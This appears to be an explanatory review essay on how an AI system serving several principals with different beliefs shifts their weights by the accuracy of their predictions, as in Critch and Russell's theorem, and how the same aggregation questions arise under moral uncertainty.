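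A robot that maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, cannot carry out the bet, because once it has seen the cake, the colour makes no difference to anybody's utility. Whatever the colour, the robot splits the cake if Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, gives it all to her if she has more, and gives it all to Bob if she has less. Letting the colour break ties doesn't help. If Alice's weight is exactly one third, for example, the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so she can never get more than 20.

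### Why the weights have to shift

The proof starts by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The robot can choose at random between two policies at the start and then stick to its choice. Because expected utilities are averages, the point for this random choice lies on the straight line between the points for the two policies. The achievable points therefore form a convex shape, one without dents.

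The robot has three options for each colour, so there are nine policies that involve no randomness. Five of them are corners of the outer edge:

| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

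Always splitting the cake gives (20, 20), which is well inside the edge.

A Pareto-optimal policy lies on this edge. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal. The bet in the third row maximises the sum whenever Alice has between 2/11 and 9/11 of the total weight.

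Critch and Russell then show that this weighted sum is also the robot's expected utility in a single imaginary decision problem. Before the robot starts, someone tosses a coin that the robot never sees, and it lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to her weight. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's goal is her utility. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and the goal is his utility. A policy that is optimal for this problem maximizes the weighted sum, so it is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob.

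The solution to a problem with a single decision-maker is standard. At each point, the robot should work out how likely it is that the coin landed on each side, given what it has observed, and choose the best action in light of that. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's side is proportional to her starting weight multiplied by the probability her prior gave to the observations. So after a history h, the robot chooses the action a that maximises

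w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂ | h, a]

where 1 stands for Alice, 2 for Bob, and the probabilities take the robot's past actions as given. If Alice and Bob have the same prior, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. If their priors differ, each person's weight rises or falls with the quality of their predictions.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving her the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so she gets all of it. The robot would split the cake if they were less confident, because when each gives their own colour probability p, the bet is worth 30p to each of them, which exceeds the 20 from splitting only if p is more than two thirds.

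The cake involves only one bet, but when a system runs for years, every observation on which its principals' predictions differ settles another. Suppose Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.5. Equal weights become about 6 to 1 in Alice's favour, since (0.6/0.5)¹⁰ is about 6.2. After fifty such observations, the weights are about 9,100 to 1, so the system has almost stopped serving Bob even though Alice's predictions are only slightly better than his.

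Mongin and Pivato's account of full deference leads to the same weights. The robot also avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem, but only by breaking one of Savage's axioms. It prefers giving Alice the whole cake to splitting it if the cake is red, but prefers splitting it if the cake is green, even though the colour doesn't affect what anyone gets. Critch admits that the imaginary coin mixes up facts and values, because it ties a view of how the world works to a view of what is worth pursuing. He suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

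### Is the bet a good idea?

Total utility is 30 under the bet and 40 if the robot splits the cake, whatever colour the cake is. A designer who uses the ex post criterion and weights Alice and Bob equally will therefore choose the split, however likely red is. The no-betting rule does not support the bet either, because no single probability could make both of them prefer it. Alice needs the chance of red to be above two thirds, and Bob needs it to be below one third. The bet loses 10 because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth only 15, the bet would only move utility from one person to the other.

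Critch and Russell defend such policies by considering what may happen if the principals cannot agree. Two nations that find a shared AI system unattractive may race to build their own, which leaves each with less time to make its system safe. Suppose each nation expects 25 from building its own system. Both will reject a shared system that gives each of them 20, but both will accept one from which each expects 27. A bet that looks wasteful compared with an equal split may still be much better than an arms race. Critch and Russell think a team might agree to share office software, or several companies a security system, for the same reason.

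This argument is about which terms people will accept, and it doesn't show whether those terms are fair. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2020), Critch called the result "not normative" and said he did not think people should make decisions this way. He used the interview itself as an example. Suppose he had agreed to it believing that the recording software protected his privacy, while Filan knew that it did not. Both would have liked the plan beforehand, but Critch would have been worse off because of his mistake. He said the same thing could happen at every step with an AI system, until a principal with inaccurate beliefs had hardly any influence left.

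Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more and seems to be a stable institution. Critch, who used to work in finance, agreed that it does some good, but pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests and the advantage of institutions that can afford the best forecasts. The worst outcome he could imagine for his research was somebody simply running the formula for people who had signed up eagerly because of false beliefs. He wanted fairness to limit such bargains but did not know what the right balance was.

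Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, adds that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the system has better information than its principals. One could instead use the system's probabilities to work out what each principal would want, which is essentially Hammond's ex post view. But principals who don't trust the system's forecasts have little reason to agree to this, and the threat of a race then returns.

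### The grid-world test

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives an early demonstration with an agent on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent the wrong way. Desai and colleagues computed a policy in advance from these two models, then ran it in both versions of the world.

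In the world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under Principal 1's model and 0.8 under Principal 2's, so eight in a row multiplied Principal 1's relative weight by about six. At frame 9, the agent turned toward goal 1. In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed, which was impossible under Principal 1's model, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

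To find out when the losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point along the route, using the loser's model of the world. In the first case, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. Even then, Principal 2 might not concede the bet, because under its model eight successful moves in a row have about a one-in-six chance. In the second case, Principal 1's expected reward fell sharply at the first slip. Critch and Russell had already made their argument about contracts conditional on the principals remaining willing to honour the deal after the bets are settled.

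The experiment shows that the policy behaves as the theorem predicts in a very simple setting, but it provides little evidence about real principals. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement even when it forgoes possible gains.

### What the principals must know and do

Critch and Russell make the demanding assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot disagree if their current opinions are common knowledge, so Alice and Bob must have started from different priors. Critch finds different priors realistic, because people differ in their genes, culture and education. But he told Filan that people hardly ever have common knowledge of what they disagree about.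 For example, two people who argue over whether a loss of privacy will make others "distressed" may find, if they talk for long enough, that they mean different things by the word.

If Bob has already peeked at the cake, Alice should treat his willingness to bet as evidence. In his 2017 paper, Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows, but he leaves how to design such trades to later work. Sharing information would often be better than betting, since it could remove the disagreement instead of leaving one side worse off, though it may be slow. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how humans and AI systems could come to agree, derives a lower bound that rules out any guarantee of efficient alignment across all tasks.

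The principals also have to report their beliefs honestly, which is not always in their interest. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought they would have good reason to be honest, because the policy rewards accurate models, but in the cake example Alice can gain by misstating her beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, says she is only 50% sure. If the cake is red, her weight is still five times Bob's, and she gets all of it. If it is green, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, which are close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Critch warned in 2017 that principals might misstate their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

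The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights. The model leaves out anything they do once the system is running. Real principals could try to change the policy, switch the system off, or interfere with what it observes. Alice, for example, would have a motive to dye the cake red.

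### When principals differ in patience

Pitis's main result concerns a different kind of disagreement, over how much the future matters. His example is a person who values both play and work. Play is worth 0.5 a day, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 a day, and its value falls by only a tenth with each day of delay. In total, working every day is worth 3, playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2, and playing every day is worth 1. The second plan is best, but it will also be best when the person repeats the calculation tomorrow, so they play every day and end up with the worst of the three.

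Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives discount the future at different rates, no way of combining them with fixed weights can satisfy the axioms of expected utility, respect shared indifference and keep the agent to its plan. The solution is again to let the weights depend on history, this time by multiplying each weight by that objective's discount factor. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 2.7, while playing for another day first scores 2.68, so the person gets to work. The shifting weights in the cake example also keep the robot to its plan. If the robot went back to equal weights after seeing a red cake, it would split the cake and break the deal.

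If an agent sticks to its plans, its preferences on the first day govern all later days. Pitis therefore proposes letting old adjustments fade, so that current preferences gradually regain influence. In one of his examples, the taste for play changes over ten days, and a slow fade still gives the first day's decision-maker 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. A similar fade could limit how much influence a poor forecaster loses in a shared AI system, but the policy might then no longer be Pareto-optimal ex ante.

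### Other work on several principals

A more basic criticism is that AI systems should not aim to maximise combined preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers often justify this aim with Harsanyi's theorem. They mention in a footnote that the theorem requires common beliefs, but they have other main objections. They argue that the preferences developers collect may not measure welfare. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. Comparing utilities between people also requires a moral argument that utility theory cannot supply. Finally, no developer able to build an impartial planner for all of humanity has an incentive to do so.

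Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow norms that the people affected have negotiated, or would agree to under fair conditions. People who disagree can each use their own system if it has little effect on outsiders. This proposal needs no common scale of value, but differing beliefs remain a problem. Two groups can accept the same norm because they make opposite predictions about its effects, as in Mongin's bridge story. The stricter version of the proposal requires each person's grounds for the norm to be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. It is more likely to expose such agreements because it examines people's reasons.

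Few researchers have followed up on Critch and Russell's theorem. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individuals had shown interest but no group had taken it up. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns the different preferences of several people by watching them work, then maximises the sum of their payoffs. More recent work also concentrates on values. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) defines the problem of heterogeneous preferences in terms of parties with conflicting values, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as a negotiation between principals whose values diverge. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) studies how to aggregate people's differing judgements about a model's outputs.

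*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers differences of belief, but for a single principal deciding whether to delegate to an AI. Under certain conditions, if it is rational for her to delegate across the full range of decisions, then learning the AI's beliefs and utilities must lead her to adopt its preferences. Two principals who both trust an AI this much may still want to bet against each other. Alice and Bob agree that the robot will see the cake's colour correctly, but they disagree about which colour it will see.

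## Does the same conflict arise when one agent is unsure which moral theory is right?

A single person can be divided in much the same way as a society. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, imagines Raphael, who has one pill that can either cure Martha's mild headache or relieve a donkey, Baldwin, of a much greater pain. Raphael knows what the pill will do in either case, but he is unsure whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's. This is *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct.

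Under moral uncertainty, moral theories take the place of people, and their rankings of prospects take the place of people's preferences. The agent's *credence* in a theory is the probability they give to its being correct. The counterpart of ex ante Pareto is that the agent should rank one prospect above another if every theory they find credible ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher.

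Even this modest condition rules out the simplest approach, which is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. If that theory ranks two options equally and every other credible theory ranks the same one higher, the agent would still be indifferent between them. Letting the other theories break ties would solve this, but a slight advantage according to a theory with 51% credence would still outweigh a disaster according to a theory with 49%.

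### Harsanyi's sum with theories instead of people

Riedener adapts Harsanyi's theorem to find an alternative. He assumes that each credible theory ranks prospects by the expected value of their outcomes, that the agent's overall ranking obeys the same expected utility axioms, and that Pareto holds across theories. Theories on which fair chances matter seem to violate these axioms, as the preference for a coin toss does in Diamond's example, but Riedener thinks one can usually fix this as Broome does, by including the chances in the description of the outcomes.

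The agent is unsure about both facts and morals, so each possibility is a pair, made up of an outcome and the theory that is correct. The axioms imply that the agent maximises the expectation of some function of these pairs. If the agent were certain of one theory, Pareto would require them to rank prospects exactly as that theory does. For each theory, the function must therefore be the theory's own measure of value, up to a choice of scale. The overall value of an option is

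V = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ

where p is the credence in a theory and G is the option's expected value on that theory.

Adding up value across moral theories requires a common scale. Suppose curing Martha is better by 1 on one theory, and helping Baldwin is better by 3 on the other. With equal credences, the sum favours Baldwin. But we could have measured value on each theory in different units, and philosophers such as Edward Gracely have called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless". Riedener defines these comparisons by what Raphael ought to prefer. If Raphael ought to be indifferent when his credence in the first theory is 0.75, then Baldwin's relief matters three times as much on the second theory as Martha's cure does on the first, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

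Riedener responds to the worry that this is circular by arguing that the definition only rules out giving a theory constant extra weight on top of its credence. The result depends mostly on the axioms. One very demanding axiom requires the agent to have a definite ranking of every pair of prospects, including odd ones like pressing a button that helps a person if one theory is correct and an animal if another is. Riedener doubts that such a ranking always exists. If one theory values only beauty and another only welfare, for example, making a painting slightly more beautiful need not settle which prospect is better. He therefore drops this axiom later in the book. The theorem also gives only the form of a consistent answer, so Raphael still has to decide how a donkey's pain on one theory compares with a headache on the other.

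### One agent, one set of beliefs

The differences of belief that complicate aggregation across a society usually do not arise for a single agent. Raphael uses the same probabilities for the facts whichever theory he is considering. Riedener makes the same point about his Pareto condition, noting that theories do not come with their own forecasts, so two theories cannot both favor a bet because of conflicting forecasts.

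The conflict can still arise if one takes the analogy between theories and a group of people too literally. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament, an idea that *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) explores. Suppose a donor is unsure whether to give to poor people or to animals, and imagines a delegate for each cause. The delegate for poor people is 90% sure that interest rates will rise, and the delegate for animals is 90% sure that they will fall. Both would vote to give the whole budget to poor people if rates rise and to animals if they fall, since each then expects to get 90% of the money instead of half. But the donor has only one probability for a rise, and at least one delegate's forecast differs from it. The delegates' agreement is therefore spurious, like the one about Mongin's bridge, and the donor can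 avoid it by giving both delegates the donor's own beliefs.

### A coin toss between theories

A concern for balance is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and can measure their values on a common scale. The agent can toss a coin between an option worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second and one with these values reversed, or choose a compromise worth 0.4 on both. These are the numbers from the kidney example, with theories instead of Ann and Bob. Both theories rank the toss higher, since its expected value is 0.5 on each, but an agent who wants a balanced result may prefer the compromise.

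Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in a draft of the bargaining paper, work out one way to value balance. They borrow the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard account of how people divide the gains from cooperation. The agent chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is an option's expected value on a theory, p is the credence in that theory, and d is its value at the *disagreement point*, the baseline from which the agent measures gains. With equal credences and a baseline of zero, this amounts to multiplying the two expected values.

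A product rewards balance, because a low value on either theory pulls it down. But its verdict depends on when the agent takes the expectation:

| Method | Coin toss | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Take each theory's expected value, then multiply | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Multiply in each state, then take the expected value | 0 | 0.16 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the first method, so their approach is ex ante and recommends the toss. When every option being considered improves on the baseline, it never overrides a ranking that both theories share. It closely resembles ex ante egalitarianism, with logarithms instead of square roots, and it ranks a toss above giving everything to one side, as Diamond does.

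Its main attraction is that it needs no common scale. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten changes every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the agent still needs a baseline, and there is no obvious candidate. It could be, for instance, the worst available result on each theory, or what the agent could expect from picking a theory at random and following it.

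Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that the answer depends on how one divides up a decision. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one:

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
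| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Under the Nash approach, Jenny should toss a coin for each problem if she treats the two separately. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one problem, she should instead choose the second row, which is worth 9 on both. Two decisions that each satisfy Pareto therefore combine into a plan that violates it. This is a serious practical problem because nobody can consider all of their life's choices at once. Riedener's sum avoids it, since maximizing the sum leads to the second row either way.

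The Nash approach also fails to capture what many people want from a compromise. James has a fixed budget for charity and is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals does more good. Even if every pound does as much good as the last, many people in his position would like to split the money. The Nash approach allows this, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide where the whole budget goes just as highly, because the expected values are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as content to toss a coin. In their draft, they tentatively prefer a form of expected value to bargaining, but in the published version they leave the question open.

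### Can an agent be unfair to a theory?

Someone who insists on splitting the money has an ex post concern, balance in the final result. Riedener considers a version of this view that applies a concave function, such as the square root, to the value of each outcome before averaging. He objects that it can contradict a theory's ranking even when the agent is certain of that theory. Suppose the agent is certain of a theory on which an even chance of 10 or 31 is worth 20.5, more than a certain 20. The square roots average 4.37 for the gamble and 4.47 for the certain 20, so the agent would choose the certain 20 despite knowing it to be worse.

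This objection works against square roots, but not against all ex post views. Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent converts the result back into the original units before averaging over states, so if we weight the theories by credence, an agent who is certain of one theory will follow it. But this view still ranks the compromise above the coin toss, as it did in the kidney case, so it contradicts both theories.

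A deeper objection is that the agent has nobody to be fair to. If Ann gets the kidney, Bob goes without one and has a complaint whatever happens to her. But if the agent follows one theory, the other theory is not harmed. At most one is correct, and if the agent has followed that one, nothing of value has been lost. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) observe in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* that moral uncertainty is formally closest to another of Harsanyi's thought experiments, in which an observer does not know which member of society they will be, since the observer will be only one person, just as only one theory will turn out to be correct.

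The objection also means that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument for overruling unanimity does not apply here. They argued that a fully informed person would choose the equal option whatever the information turned out to be, but full information now includes which moral theory is correct. Someone who knew both that and how the coin would land would choose the toss if the two matched, since 1 is better than 0.4, and the compromise if they didn't.

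The best reply is that the agent will soon see how the coin lands but may never learn which theory is correct. Whichever way it lands, they will then face an even chance of having achieved 1 or nothing. An agent who is cautious about moral risk would prefer a certain 0.4, and knows this before the toss. On this view, the compromise is meant to avoid a serious moral mistake rather than to treat the theories fairly. The agent then needs a reason to be more cautious about moral risk than about ordinary, empirical risk.

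Dietrich and Jabarian show how the two attitudes can differ. In their example, an agent has equal credence in two theories that are both averse to risk. Each values an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, rather than at the average of 2. Option 1 carries only moral risk, because its outcome is certain but is worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. Option 2 carries only empirical risk, because it has an even chance of an outcome that both theories value at 4 and one that both value at 0. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish four ways to maximise expected value:

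| Version | What the agent averages | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | each theory's value for the option | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post | each theory's value for each final outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante | each theory's value for a single gamble that combines both kinds of risk | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | each theory's value for the moral gamble that remains once the outcome is known | 1 | 2 |

The standard version applies caution only to empirical risk, and the reverse version only to moral risk. The choice of version also affects whether Pareto is satisfied. Suppose a third option is worth 1.5 for certain on both theories. Both theories rank it above option 2, which they value at 1, and so does the standard version. But the ex post and reverse versions give option 2 a score of 2, so they rank it above the third option. Unanimity and judging outcomes first can therefore conflict even without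 any concern for balance between theories.

All four versions still rank the coin toss above the compromise, however. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that the versions agree if the agent is certain that the correct theory ranks prospects by the expected value of their outcomes. Both theories in the coin toss case do this, so every version gives the toss 0.5 and the compromise 0.4. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) gave a conditional defence of taking one's attitude to all risk from the credible theories instead of imposing a separate attitude. An agent who prefers the compromise has to impose a separate attitude, because neither theory recommends such caution. Doing so is coherent, but the imposed attitude is a weaker reason for overruling unanimity than Bob's complaint about the kidney.

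### Learning what is right

The shared robot in Critch and Russell's theorem also behaves like a morally uncertain agent. It acts as if it were unsure whether Alice's or Bob's utility function is the right one, and it treats the colour of a cake as evidence of which one is correct.

Someone who really is unsure about morality should also update by Bayes' rule. But the probabilities they give to an observation are their own, and usually the same whichever theory is correct. A cake is equally likely to be red whether or not animals matter, so seeing its colour shouldn't change the agent's credences in the theories. Dietrich and Jabarian build this independence into their model by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the credence in each theory.

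Copying the robot's rule would lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose the donor again imagines one delegate for poor people and one for animals, each with its own weather forecasts. If the first delegate's forecasts were consistently slightly more accurate, the donor would end up almost certain that animals don't matter.

Facts can sometimes be evidence about morality. If someone accepts a moral code only because they trust the prophet who taught it, they should become less confident in the code when the prophet's predictions fail. Riedener's framework allows such links, because the probabilities of outcomes can depend on which theory is correct. But the agent needs a reason to believe in the link, and the size of the update depends on the link's strength. The robot needs no such reason to give Alice the cake, because it is only settling a bet that she and Bob both wanted to make.
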